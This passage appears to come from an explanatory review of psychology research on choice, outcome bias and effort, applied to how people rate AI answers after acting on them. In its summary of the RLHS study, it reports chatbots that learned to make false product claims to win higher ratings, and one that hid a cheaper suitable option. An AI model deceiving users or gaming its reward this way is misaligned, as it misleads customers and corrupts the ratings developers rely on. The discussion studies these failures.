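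Another paper, *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants on the idea that people feel luckier when they pick their own lottery ticket, even if every ticket has the same chance. Choosing rarely made participants think a good outcome was more likely, unless it really was. This makes it harder to generalize from the racetrack bettors who became more confident after placing their bets. The bettors had staked money on a horse they had reasons to favour, whereas someone picking between identical tickets has no such reasons to defend.

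### Whether the decision has to be free

In the usual account of dissonance, people need to justify an action only if they could have refused. The largest test of this idea used a different method from the free-choice experiment. Researchers asked participants to argue in writing for something they opposed, then measured whether their opinions had moved towards what they wrote. They told some participants that they were free to refuse and simply instructed the others to write.

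Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran this experiment in 39 laboratories in 19 countries, with 4,898 participants. They based it on a 1983 study that had only 10 people in each group and found an implausibly large effect (d = 2.40). In most laboratories, students wrote arguments for raising tuition fees at their own university. A third group suggested other policies for the university.

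About 2,700 students rated the proposal from 1 to 9 before and after writing. Support rose by 1.00 point among those who were free to refuse and by 0.97 among those who were not. Being free to refuse therefore made almost no difference, although students in the first group did report feeling freer to decline. Support rose by 0.47 among students who wrote about other policies.

Arguing for the fee increase shifted students' opinions about half a point more than writing about something else did. But the students who had not argued for the increase also shifted, by nearly half as much as those who had. Without that comparison group, the researchers could have attributed the full one-point rise to writing the arguments.

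Vaidis and colleagues also found that students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students who were free to refuse, the most conflicted were the least in favour of the increase afterwards. This doesn't fit the idea that discomfort made them change their minds, though someone who dislikes a proposal intensely may feel conflicted for longer. Students may instead have persuaded themselves by thinking of good arguments.

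The journal later published comments on the study. In *From the illusion of choice to actual control*, Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024) reanalysed the data by how free each student said they felt, instead of by which group the student was in. Among students who argued for the increase, only those who felt very free shifted their views towards what they had written. Pauer and colleagues concluded that perceived freedom still matters, and that the original study's instructions may have been a poor way to change it.

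*When Replication Fails*, a reply by Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), pointed out that students were not randomly assigned to feel free. Those who strongly opposed higher fees may have felt less free while writing in favour of them, and they were less likely to change their minds. That would produce the pattern Pauer and colleagues found even if feeling free had no effect. Sceptics raise the same objection about the ratings of users who act on AI answers.

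In a different comment, Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones noted that students who received instructions still rated their freedom near the middle of the scale. If they felt free enough to experience dissonance, the two groups would have been too similar to show a difference. Sleegers and colleagues found that this group did feel freer than in most earlier studies. But in nine of those studies the corresponding group felt even freer, and researchers still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory. Sleegers and colleagues accept that one failed replication doesn't refute the theory, since it tested only one method.

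The replication provides little evidence about choosing between two good drafts, because the students were arguing against their own opinion and had no alternatives to compare. But it casts doubt on the idea that people rationalize only decisions they make freely. If an employer requires staff to use an AI tool and write a case for its recommendation, the staff's opinion of the recommendation might rise as much as if they had volunteered.

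### Why the experiments disagree

| Study | What people did first | What researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enisman and colleagues | Made choices in corrected free-choice experiments | Change in preference | d = 0.40 |
| Alós-Ferrer and Granic | Took an obviously better lottery | Later choices between lotteries | No effect |
| Vaidis and colleagues | Argued for a policy most opposed | Opinion of the policy | No effect of freedom, but an effect of arguing |

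The lottery experiment differs from most free-choice experiments in at least four ways. Its first choice involved no trade-off, it paid real money, its options had exact values, and it measured later choices instead of liking. Any of these differences might explain why it found no effect, but some are more plausible than others.

Real stakes are probably not the explanation. Chen and Risen found more evidence of an effect when students expected to take home the print they picked than when most of their choices had no consequences. People in Brehm's experiment also believed they would keep the product they chose. Hypothetical answers can be careless, as Alós-Ferrer and Granic point out, but carelessness alone would not make people favour what they had chosen.

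Measuring later choices doesn't seem to be the explanation either. Participants in the swapped-photograph experiment often changed their later choices to match the face they believed they had picked. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* found a similar pattern in long series of food choices. The best predictions of later choices came from assuming that each choice raised the value of the chosen food and lowered that of the rejected one. Participants made those choices themselves, so the result is less secure than one from an experiment that assigned choices at random.

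That leaves two conditions, trade-offs and vague options. People can easily persuade themselves that they prefer one face, snack or painting to another, because no fact contradicts them. This is harder with a lottery whose prize and probability are stated. But the participants in the lottery experiment also had no trade-off to justify, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more.

Acting on personal advice resembles the free-choice experiments in both respects. The man with two drafts to his brother has to weigh warmth against brevity, and there is no exact measure of how good either draft is. If choosing changes ratings anywhere, it probably does so for personal advice. A user who asks an assistant to find a flight and takes the cheaper of two otherwise identical ones is like someone choosing between lotteries, and has no reason to like the flight more after booking it. Many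 coding tasks fall in between, because a test can show whether the code runs but not whether its structure is elegant.

However, selection is probably stronger in ordinary use than in any of these experiments. Free-choice experiments deliberately offer people two items they like about equally, which limits how much they can already prefer the one they choose. AI users receive answers ranging from excellent to useless and can ignore the bad ones, so their opinions of the answers before acting may differ much more than a participant's opinions of two similar prints. Even if choosing has an effect as large as Enisman and colleagues found, a raw comparison between users who acted and users who didn't could still be mostly selection.

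### Who leaves a rating

Users select themselves a second time when they decide whether to rate an answer. Hu, Pavlou and Zhang described both steps for online shopping in *Overcoming the J-Shaped Distribution of Product Reviews* (2009). The first, which they called purchasing bias, is that people who expect to like a product are more likely to buy it, and so to review it. The second, under-reporting bias, is that buyers with moderate opinions are less likely to write a review than those who are delighted or angry.

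Together, the two biases produce many five-star reviews, some one-star reviews and few in between. On a graph, this looks roughly like the letter J. When Hu and colleagues asked a whole group of people to rate the same music album, the ratings clustered much nearer the middle. The average of a J-shaped set of reviews can be misleading. If 70 people give five stars, 10 give three and 20 give one, the average is four stars, even though nobody gave four.

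Acting on an AI answer resembles buying a product, but shoppers mostly review things they have bought, while an AI user can press thumbs down on a draft he never sends. Thumbs data therefore mix ratings from users who acted on the answer with ratings from users who didn't, in proportions that depend on who bothers to press the button.

Under-reporting can either hide the effect of selection or exaggerate it. If the earlier illustration is scaled up to 100,000 readers, 45,000 send the draft. Of these, 32,000 would give a thumbs up if asked and 13,000 a thumbs down. Of the 55,000 who don't send it, 28,000 would give a thumbs up and 27,000 a thumbs down. If 1% of non-senders leave a rating, and their opinion doesn't affect whether they do, 51% of their ratings will be positive, the same share as if all of them had rated.

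If 2% of satisfied senders and 4% of dissatisfied ones press a button, the developer receives 640 thumbs up and 520 thumbs down from senders. That is 55% positive, and the 20-point gap between senders and non-senders shrinks to 4 points. If the rates are reversed, the developer receives 1,280 thumbs up and 260 thumbs down, or 83% positive, and the gap grows to 32 points. The senders' opinions are the same in both cases, and none of them has rationalized anything.

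A button that records only approval, such as Meta's Love reaction, makes this harder to detect, because a missing reaction could mean that the user disliked the reply, thought it was fine or never considered reacting. Wang and colleagues designed their correction for this kind of problem.

Automatic signals, such as Cursor's record of accepted and rejected suggestions, avoid some of the under-reporting. But a measure of how long accepted edits stay in the codebase leaves out the rejected ones, so it still has the equivalent of purchasing bias. A high survival rate could mean that the suggestions were good, or that programmers had already rejected the bad ones.

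## The view that acting shows users what an answer was worth

In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a woman who cooked a recipe from a chatbot. The recipe had looked useful, but parts of it confused her, so she turned to YouTube for help, and the meal "was not as much as I expected." By the end of the meal she thought less of the recipe, but her opinion was better informed.

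People mostly ask for advice because they want something to happen. If an answer's value lies in its consequences, a rating given before the user acts is a forecast of that value, while one given afterward can reflect what happened. On this view, outcome information is the most useful part of a rating.

This argument supports hindsight ratings much better than post-action ones. A man who has just sent a message to his brother doesn't know how his brother will take it. His rating is still a forecast, and he now has a motive to keep it favourable. He may have learned a little by acting, for example by noticing a clumsy phrase while copying the draft, but most of what he could learn depends on the reply.

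### Expectations and results

Expectation-disconfirmation theory is consumer researchers' standard account of how opinions change once people use what they bought. It holds that people form an expectation of a product, use it, and compare its performance with what they expected. The difference, called disconfirmation, is positive if the product does better than expected and negative if it does worse. Oliver (1980), in *A Cognitive Model of the Antecedents and Consequences of Satisfaction Decisions*, proposed that satisfaction depends on both the expectation and the disconfirmation, and that satisfaction then influences people's attitudes and whether they intend to buy again. A two-stage field study of people who did and didn't get a flu vaccination supported the model.

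The theory implies that a hindsight rating of an AI answer depends partly on what the assistant promised. Suppose the brother's reply is worth 4 out of 7 to the man. That is 2 points worse than he expected if the assistant told him to expect a 6, but 1 point better if it told him to expect a 3, even though the draft and the reply are the same. Hindsight ratings would therefore penalise overpromising, but they might also reward needless pessimism.

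An assistant could gain only a limited amount this way. *Models of Consumer Satisfaction Formation* (Tse and Wilton, 1988) reports a laboratory experiment in which perceived performance affected satisfaction directly, in addition to the effects of expectation and disconfirmation. A cold reply would still disappoint a man who expected it. TheorizeIt's reference page *Expectation confirmation theory* similarly notes that people who expect something bad and get it are unlikely to be satisfied.

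The link between disconfirmation and satisfaction is well established. Szymanski and Henard's *Customer Satisfaction* (2001) combined the published findings and reported that disconfirmation and equity (roughly, how fairly customers feel treated) had the strongest average relationships with satisfaction. *The Expectancy-Disconfirmation Model and Citizen Satisfaction with Public Services*, by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, also found support for the theory, though results varied with research design. However, some studies measure disconfirmation by asking people afterwards whether a product beat their expectations. People who have talked themselves into liking a purchase might say that it did, so a strong correlation doesn't rule out rationalization.

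### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, apply a similar idea to the training of AI assistants. They argue that someone who rates advice at the end of a conversation has to guess what following it will lead to, and that the assistant can influence the guess. Their name for the value a person expects at that point is foresight value. Hindsight value is the value that a separate predictive model, called a world model, expects without relying on what the assistant told the user. In simplified form:

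foresight value = Σ b(s) × U(s)

hindsight value = Σ w(s) × U(s)

Here s is a possible state of the world, such as a television having or lacking 8K resolution. U(s) is how well things would turn out for the user in that state, b(s) is the probability the user assigns to it after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability the world model assigns to it. Σ is the sum over all possible states.

Suppose a customer needs an 8K television and is considering one whose resolution the shop doesn't know. Buying it is worth 1 if it has 8K and −1 if it doesn't. If the chatbot admits that it doesn't know, the customer might put the chance of 8K at 50%, which gives a foresight value of 0. If the chatbot says that the television has 8K and the customer is 95% sure of this, the foresight value rises to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. But the claim doesn't change the television, and a world model that isn't given the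 claim would still assign a 50% chance, so the hindsight value of buying stays at 0.

Training a chatbot to raise foresight value therefore rewards it for making false claims that people believe. Liang and colleagues describe this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. The world model doesn't have to be very accurate to remove this incentive, because the assistant can't change the model's mistakes by telling the user something different.

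They also calculated how far ahead an evaluator needs to see. If rewards are discounted by a factor of γ per step and the evaluator sees N steps of results, the estimated difference in value between two assistants is off by at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ), where R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in a single step. With γ = 0.9 and rewards between −1 and 1, the maximum error is about 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. An evaluator who sees only the early results may therefore learn little about advice whose effects are slow, such as advice on choosing a career.

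The mathematics also assumes that evaluators' choices depend only on the rewards they observe, with some random error. This excludes rationalization, in which someone judges the same result more kindly if it came from his own decision. The argument shows that hindsight can correct mistaken forecasts, but not that it corrects people's tendency to defend what they did.

### Training on simulated results

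Waiting for real consequences would be slow, and exposing people to bad ones would be unethical. Liang and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation (RLHS), simulates the consequences instead. They tested it on chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. In the shopping version, training worked as follows:

1. The chatbot, a small language model, receives the prices and eight features of three products. The customer can't see the features and has to ask about them.
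2. A larger language model plays the customer, who has one essential requirement. It talks to the chatbot and then buys one of the products or nothing.
3. The larger model, now acting as the world model, supplies the result. In the main version, called partial hindsight, this is limited information such as whether the purchased product meets the requirement.
4. The larger model compares conversations with two shops' chatbots, including the results, and picks the service it finds more satisfactory.
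5. These comparisons train the chatbot. One version of the method trains a reward model first, as in standard RLHF. Another, called direct preference optimization, adjusts the chatbot without a separate reward model.

For each type of advice, they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and another 1,000 for validation. As a baseline, they trained other chatbots on immediate feedback, which the simulated customer gave without seeing any results.

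They scored each purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible purchase scored 1. They also converted satisfaction ratings to a scale from −1 to 1. In one test, customers of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback gave it an average rating of 0.97, but their average true utility was −0.71. Training with partial hindsight lowered the rating to 0.41 but raised true utility to 0.18. When the small chatbot model also served as the world model, true utility was still 0.12, which fits the argument that the simulated results don't need to be perfect.

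The immediate ratings were too high because the chatbot had misled its customers, so rationalization isn't needed to explain them. No human customer took part in the training. Liang and colleagues checked their simulated customer against 30 people in each of ten scenarios. Its preferred shop matched the majority's every time, and its actions matched people's 95% of the time. But a majority preference can stay the same even if some people are biased, so the check doesn't show whether the people were rationalizing.

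### What happened when people saw the results

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people online to use the trained chatbots. Each person received a shopping list and a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could ask the chatbot about the feature or the price. After deciding whether to buy, they rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers were then told whether the product met the requirement, but non-buyers received no further information. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used that choice to measure regret.

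| Average result | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained with RLHS |
|---|---|---|
| Rating after deciding, before the result | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People liked the two chatbots about equally until they saw the results. Ratings of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback then fell by 1.09 points, while ratings of the other barely changed. Expectation-disconfirmation theory predicts this pattern, since the first chatbot had raised expectations that its products didn't meet. The fall among disappointed buyers was probably larger, because the average includes people who bought nothing and learned nothing new.

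Liang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the ratings people gave the first chatbot before the result and how well those people did, but they did find one for the RLHS chatbot. A rating given before the result can therefore be informative if the assistant is honest, but dishonesty can make it nearly worthless.

People gave the first rating, which Liang and colleagues call "immediate", after deciding whether to buy, so it is a post-action rating. The 3.74 might already include some rationalization, and there is no pre-action rating to compare it with. The 1.09-point fall is not a measure of rationalization either, because the buyers had received new evidence that would have led even an entirely unbiased person to lower the rating.

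The study shows that clear bad news can outweigh whatever rationalization was present. As a rough comparison, the average effect of choosing found by Enisman and colleagues would equal about 0.4 points on this scale, and the bad news lowered ratings by more than twice that.

The conditions also made it easy for people to change their minds. The shopping trip was imaginary, the requirement wasn't their own, and most people finished in about five minutes for $1.10. They could return the product, and the result was a plain fact. The second rating asked them to take the new information into account.

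### Results that are late, unclear or missing

Gebreegziabher and colleagues tried to collect later ratings in everyday life by having eight people use a browser extension for two weeks. When participants finished a chatbot conversation on a topic such as travel, shopping or homework, the extension prompted them for a rating. If they later opened an email with similar wording, the extension showed them the conversation again and prompted them for another rating.

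The extension recorded 182 conversations but obtained both ratings for only 71, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 of the 71 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant, an estate agent, confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy, relying on ChatGPT's description of it. Acting on the answer revealed its mistake to her, because a colleague replied that the policy had been repealed. She then lowered her opinion of the answer.

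These results are weak evidence that acting improves ratings. Trust was the only one of five measures to show a statistically significant change (p = 0.045), and one such result in five could easily be luck. A similar email doesn't prove that anyone had acted. There was also no comparison group that was simply asked again after two days, so some of the fall could be ordinary drift. Some of the reasons participants gave for changing their minds, such as checking other sources and having more time to think, don't require acting on the answer.

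The user's next message is a source of hindsight that is easier to collect. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* describes giving the model that message and recalculating how likely each word of its original reply would have been. If a word becomes less likely, this counts as evidence that the word was a mistake. The method cannot use a result that the user never reports.

Even a quick, clear result shows only how the chosen option turned out. Liang and colleagues describe a customer who needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two dishwashers had them, one at $950 and one at $770. A chatbot trained with partial hindsight had learned to withhold information that customers would never discover, and it said that only the $950 model met the requirement. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted as promised, so they would have had no reason to complain.

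The same problem affects advice not to act. If an assistant persuades the man to leave his brother alone, he won't find out whether a message would have ended the quarrel. His later rating would depend on the same guess as his first, and perhaps also on a wish to believe that staying silent was wise.

### Judging decisions by luck

Good advice can turn out badly by chance, and people tend to blame the advice. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, defined outcome bias as letting results affect the judgment of a decision in ways irrelevant to its quality. They asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and add five years to his life expectancy but killed 8% of patients. Students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the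 operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died. Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 points.

The students knew the risks in advance, so the result was no evidence of whether the physician had chosen well. Seven of the eight students Baron and Hershey asked said that results shouldn't count, yet those seven also showed the bias. In a later experiment, even the result of a declined gamble affected judgments. Participants judged the decision to decline more favorably if the gamble would have lost.

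*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one result. The average rating was 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. The effect was d = 1.10 when the physician had decided and d = 0.77 when the patient had. The replication used a single scenario. No group rated the decision without knowing the result, so the study can't show whether success raised ratings or failure lowered them.

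Most of Aiyer and colleagues' participants said that results should count, which might mean that they understood a "good decision" to be one that worked out. The 44 who said results shouldn't count still rated the decision 0.75 points higher after success.

Baron and Hershey point out that it can be fair to judge a decision by its results when the decision maker knew things that the judge doesn't, or when the results help people estimate the odds for similar decisions in future. Both conditions often apply to AI answers. Users rarely know how strong the grounds for an answer were, and a developer can see how the same kind of advice worked out for thousands of people. Luck played little part in Liang and colleagues' study, because whether the television had 8K was already settled. A chatbot that said it did without good grounds had given a bad answer.

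Luck is also less of a problem in large datasets. Suppose a warm draft gets a friendly reply 60% of the time and a blunt one 50% of the time. If one person sends the warm draft and another sends the blunt one, the warm draft does better 30% of the time, the blunt one does better 20% of the time, and otherwise they tie. A single comparison is poor evidence, but over thousands of pairs the warm draft's advantage would become clear. Unlike rationalization, outcome bias would then add mostly noise, which averages out.

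Averaging ratings fails when the harm is rare but serious. Suppose an assistant tells people to skip a backup before updating their computers. For 99 people in 100, this saves ten minutes. The other person loses files that took 100 hours to create. On average, the advice loses people about 50 minutes each, but if everyone rates it by their own result, 99% of the ratings are thumbs up. The developer would also need to know how bad the worst results were, which a count of thumbs doesn't measure.

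Baron and Hershey tested how people judge other people's decisions, but they suggested that people may also take credit or blame for their own luck, becoming smug after success and self-reproachful after failure. *Can advisors eliminate the outcome bias in judgements and outcome-based emotions?* describes an experiment in which people made investments whose results depended on chance. Advice that removed doubt about the quality of a decision could eliminate outcome bias in people's judgments of it, especially after bad results. But people who had received advice had stronger emotional reactions to bad results, controlling for how good they thought their decisions were. An AI user might similarly accept that the advice was sound and still press thumbs down because he is upset.

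## Whether effort spent on an answer raises its rating

Suppose the man writing to his brother spends an hour working through six drafts with the assistant before he gets one he is willing to send. He hasn't acted on any of them yet, but the time he spent might affect how he rates the sixth.

Three psychological effects could be involved. Effort justification is valuing something more because it was hard to get. The IKEA effect is valuing something more because one helped to make it. The sunk cost effect is continuing with something because of what one has already spent on it. This last effect concerns what people do, not how much they like the result. For example, a user might ask for a seventh draft because he has already spent an hour, even though he thinks the assistant is hopeless.

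### Difficult initiations

In *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959), Aronson and Mills suggested that people who travel a long way to see a film should be more impressed by it than people who see it at their local cinema. They tested the idea on 63 female students who had volunteered for a discussion group about sex. To get in, some had to read obscene words and explicit passages aloud to the experimenter, others read something milder, and the rest read nothing. They all then listened to the same recording of a deliberately dull discussion about the sexual behaviour of animals. The average total scores they gave the discussion were about 98 after the severe initiation, 82 after the mild one and 80 after none.

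Dissonance theory explains this as a conflict between "I embarrassed myself to join" and "the group is boring", which the women could reduce by deciding the group was interesting. Everyone rated the same recording, so differences in quality can't explain the result. But *The Effect of Perceived Effort on Reward Valuation* points out that the experiment varied embarrassment as a stand-in for effort. The explicit passages might also have made the women expect a more exciting group.

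Gerard and Mathewson tried to rule out such explanations in *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966), using electric shocks instead of embarrassing passages. Severe shocks made people like the group more only if they had taken the shocks to join it. *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (Kamau, 2013) repeated the original experiment with 70 people and found that the effect of a severe initiation depended on whether people received a reward for completing it. A reward gives people another reason for what they went through, so dissonance theory would predict that someone paid a salary to write prompts inflates ratings less than the man writing to his brother.

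### Sunk costs and paid advice

Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, studied 60 people buying season tickets at a university theatre. All the buyers had come prepared to pay the full $15, but the sellers gave randomly chosen buyers a discount of $2 or $7. In the first half of the season, those who had paid full price attended 4.1 plays on average, compared with about 3.3 for those with either discount. The difference faded in the second half.

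Later evidence is mixed. In *Tuition Fees and Sunk-Cost Effects*, Ketel and colleagues (2016) gave random discounts to students who had signed up for extra tutorials, and found little sign overall that those who paid more attended more.

People's responsibility for a decision may matter as well as what they put into it. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* describes a 1976 experiment by Staw, in which 240 students made imaginary investment decisions for a company. They committed more to a failing investment if they had chosen it themselves. By analogy, a user who picked an assistant might persist with it longer than a user whose employer picked it.

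Gino (2008) tested whether cost affects the use of advice in *Do we listen to advice just because we paid for it?* People made an estimate, saw an adviser's estimate and could then revise their own. A common measure in such experiments is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

The weight people give to advice is how far they move toward it, as a fraction of the gap between their first guess and the advice. Someone who first guesses 1850, is advised 1900 and settles on 1875 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In three experiments, people relied more on advice they had paid for than on free advice, even though price was unrelated to quality. Gino attributed this to the same causes as the sunk cost effect.

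These experiments measured attendance, investment and reliance on advice, so they don't show that paying for an AI subscription makes users rate the AI's answers higher. Payment could still affect ratings indirectly. If subscribers follow more of the answers they receive, they will more often rate an answer after acting on it, when they may have a decision to defend.

### Things people help to make

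In *The IKEA effect* (2012), Norton, Mochon and Ariely had half of 52 people assemble a plain storage box and gave the other half one already assembled. The builders offered an average of $0.78 to keep their box, while the others offered $0.48. In another experiment, people who had to stop before the last steps of assembly offered $0.59, compared with $1.46 from those who finished.

The finding about unfinished boxes matters for AI use because many long exchanges with an assistant never produce what the user wanted. If effort raises ratings only when it succeeds, an hour of prompting might raise the rating of a draft that finally works but not of one that still has the wrong tone.

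Editing a draft also differs from assembling a box because the result depends on who does it. Users who edit a message make it sound more like themselves, so they may rate the edited version higher because it really is better for their purpose, even if a stranger sees no improvement.

### Work done with AI tools

People seem to overrate what they make with AI. In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2024) ran an art competition in which participants used an image generator. Those who created an image rated it about 2 points higher on a 0-to-10 scale than people who had not entered the competition did. The difference is about 0.8 standard deviations, twice the average effect that Enisman and colleagues found for choosing.

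Effort is probably not the main reason for that gap. Participants took about six minutes on average to make and select an image, and half of those who entered generated no more than two images. They had asked for a picture they wanted and picked the version they liked best, so it should have suited their taste better than a stranger's picture. They also had a financial reason to rate it highly, because the ten best-rated entries each won $25. Pride of authorship is a less likely cause, because competitors were more inclined than the creators themselves to call the creators authors of their images.

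Joshi and Vogel (2025), in *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership*, made people work harder to get a short story from an AI. Anyone whose prompt was shorter than 150 words had to hold down the submit button for up to a minute, or move a slider up and down as many as 225 times (203 for a 15-word prompt). Among 29 participants, the median rating of how much the story felt like their own rose from 28 out of 100 with an ordinary button to 41 with the held button and 48 with the slider. One participant felt more connected to the story "since I sort of had to work for it".

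Some people wrote longer prompts to avoid the extra work, so their stories contained more of their own ideas. But ownership was more closely related to how hard people felt they had worked than to prompt length. Everyone used the ordinary button first, so practice could explain part of the increase. In a second experiment, 30 people also saw suggestions for expanding their prompts, and they again felt more ownership with the held button and the slider.

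Joshi and Vogel did not ask how good the stories were, and people can feel that a text is their own without thinking it good. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) gives some reason to think the two are connected. Participants felt less ownership of goals a language model had written for them than of goals they wrote themselves. They also considered the model's goals less important, although those goals scored much higher on a formal checklist. The difference in ownership statistically accounted for the whole difference in importance. But the study varied who wrote the goals, not ownership itself, so something else about writing a goal might have affected both.

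Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, asked 250 people to recall one creative work they had made with AI and one they had made without it. On seven-point scales, participants rated the quality of the AI-assisted work at 4.92 on average and the unassisted work at 5.38. They also said the AI-assisted work had taken less effort, and the difference in quality disappeared once the analysis controlled for effort. That could mean people mark down work that came easily, but it could equally mean that careful work tends to be better.

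### A test of allowing revisions

Ahmed, Alomar and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Interventions*, came closer to a direct test. They had AI build small apps to help people walk more, eat better or spend less time on their phones. They randomly assigned participants either to receive a finished app or to be able to ask for up to three revisions. When the AI did not tailor the app to the participant's interests, sessions took a median of 28 minutes with revisions and 20 without. If effort raises ratings, the people who revised their apps should have liked them more.

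In the experiment, allowing revisions made no clear difference to satisfaction, sense of ownership or any of the other nine outcomes. Tailoring the app to a participant's interests without allowing revisions did raise ownership (d = 0.42), though this result was exploratory. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that people feel an app is theirs when they recognise themselves in it, and that the labour they put in matters less.

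The result counts against a large effect of effort, but not a small one. With 60 people in each group, the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about half a standard deviation. The apps also differed between the groups. Each revision rebuilt the whole app and could remove things the participant had liked, and one participant preferred the second version to the final one. Effort might have raised ratings while poor revisions lowered them by a similar amount.

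Extra work also failed to increase ownership in *AI Personalization Paradox* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2026). In this experiment, 46 people read articles and then wrote an essay with AI help. One group knew that the AI would base its suggestions only on passages they highlighted. They highlighted more and read for longer than the other group, but felt less ownership of the essay. They also edited less, so they had moved their effort from writing the essay to supplying the AI with material.

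### Waiting, and effort that users see

Waiting for an answer takes time but little effort, yet it can change how users rate the answer. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) delayed a chatbot's replies by 2, 9 or 20 seconds. All 240 participants received replies from the same model. On a seven-point scale, they rated the replies 5.76 for thoughtfulness after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They also found replies more useful after 9 seconds than after 2, but the delay had no significant effect on trust.

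Participants in all the groups reported working about equally hard, so this doesn't look like effort justification. Of the 140 who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking, and fewer suspected a technical fault. Tan and colleagues also cite a study in which users of image generators sometimes rated identical pictures higher when they took longer to appear.

The effort heuristic is the tendency to judge something's quality by how much work seems to have gone into it, and people apply it to both human and machine work. *Struggle Premium* (Sultana, Islam and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 70 people, mostly students, and 73% said they would pay more for human-made art than for AI art. Participants most often named videos of the creative process as a sign of effort. The survey recorded what people said they valued, which is weak evidence of how they would rate a particular work.

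For a developer, it matters whether the effort was the user's or seemed to be the model's. If a user overrates a message because he spent an hour working on it, someone who reads only the finished version won't share his bias. But if a slow reply or a display of the model's reasoning makes an answer seem careful, anyone who sees the delay or the reasoning may rate the answer too highly. A developer could then raise ratings by adding a delay, without improving the answers.

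### Long exchanges that fail

Long exchanges might instead end in low ratings, because users often keep prompting when the assistant keeps getting something wrong. In *From Prompts to Worlds* (2026), people who generated 3D scenes often stopped because they had run out of credits, not because they were satisfied. Repeated failures made some of them sceptical of the tool. *POET* (2025) found that users of an improved image generator were more satisfied and needed fewer rounds of prompting.

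Ahmed and colleagues saw a similar pattern among the 120 people who could revise their apps. Average satisfaction was 5.00 out of 7 for those who asked for one revision, 4.81 for two and 3.72 for three. Participants chose how many revisions to request, and Ahmed and colleagues think those who requested the most had probably started with the worst apps. If revising itself had spoiled the experience, they would have expected people's sense of control to fall too, but it didn't.

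A correlation between the length of a conversation and its rating can't show how effort affects ratings. Suppose some users get a draft worth 6 out of 7 on the first attempt, while others need six attempts to get one worth 4.5. If each extra attempt raises a user's rating of the final draft by 0.1 points, the second group will rate theirs 5. The longer conversations will then be rated a full point lower, even though effort raised those ratings by half a point.

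The opposite error is also possible. Long conversations might have high ratings even if effort has no effect, because users abandon hopeless conversations early and some continue for a long time when each draft is better than the last. A developer could limit the comparison to conversations whose final answers were equally good, but would need a measure of quality that captured what each user wanted. An outside judge wouldn't know, as the man does, whether a sentence will remind his brother of an old argument.

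### Varying effort while keeping the answer the same

An experiment could avoid these problems by giving all participants the same final answer and randomly assigning how they reach it. For example, participants might have to decline a friend's wedding invitation using a message the researchers wrote in advance.

| Group | What happens before the final message appears |
|---|---|
| Immediate | Nothing |
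| Waiting | A ten-minute wait |
| Slider | Ten minutes of moving a slider to submit the request |
| Watching | Ten minutes watching a recording of someone else improve the message |
| Working | Ten minutes improving the message with the assistant |

The working group would start with a flawed draft and tell the assistant what to fix. A hidden script would make sure that every participant's corrections led to the same message. Each person in the watching group would see one of these sessions, including all the earlier drafts, because a mediocre message can look good after five bad ones, whether or not the reader did any work.

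If the slider group rated the message higher than the waiting group did, that would be evidence of effort justification, because moving a slider contributes nothing to the text. If the working group rated it higher than the watching group did, that would show the combined effect of doing the work and helping to make the message. Any difference between the watching and waiting groups would reflect what people infer from seeing the earlier drafts and someone else's effort.

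Participants should rate the message before deciding whether to send it, so that the rating doesn't also reflect a wish to justify that decision. The researchers would also need ratings from people who gave up. Otherwise the group that worked on the message might look more satisfied only because its most frustrated members had left.

The experiment could test the opposing prediction by leaving one fault in the final message for half of the participants in each group. If the result for unfinished storage boxes carries over to messages, work should raise the rating of the corrected message more than that of the faulty one, and people who had spent ten minutes asking for the same correction might rate the faulty message lower than people who had only watched would. An 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2 between any two groups would require about 390 people in each, more than six times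 as many as Ahmed and colleagues had.

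## What users report after acting on AI answers

Data from real users is harder to interpret than data from experiments with photographs or storage boxes, because nobody controls which users act on an AI answer or what they learn before rating it. The largest such dataset is the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed alongside their 1.5 million Claude conversations.

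### Thumbs ratings of Claude conversations

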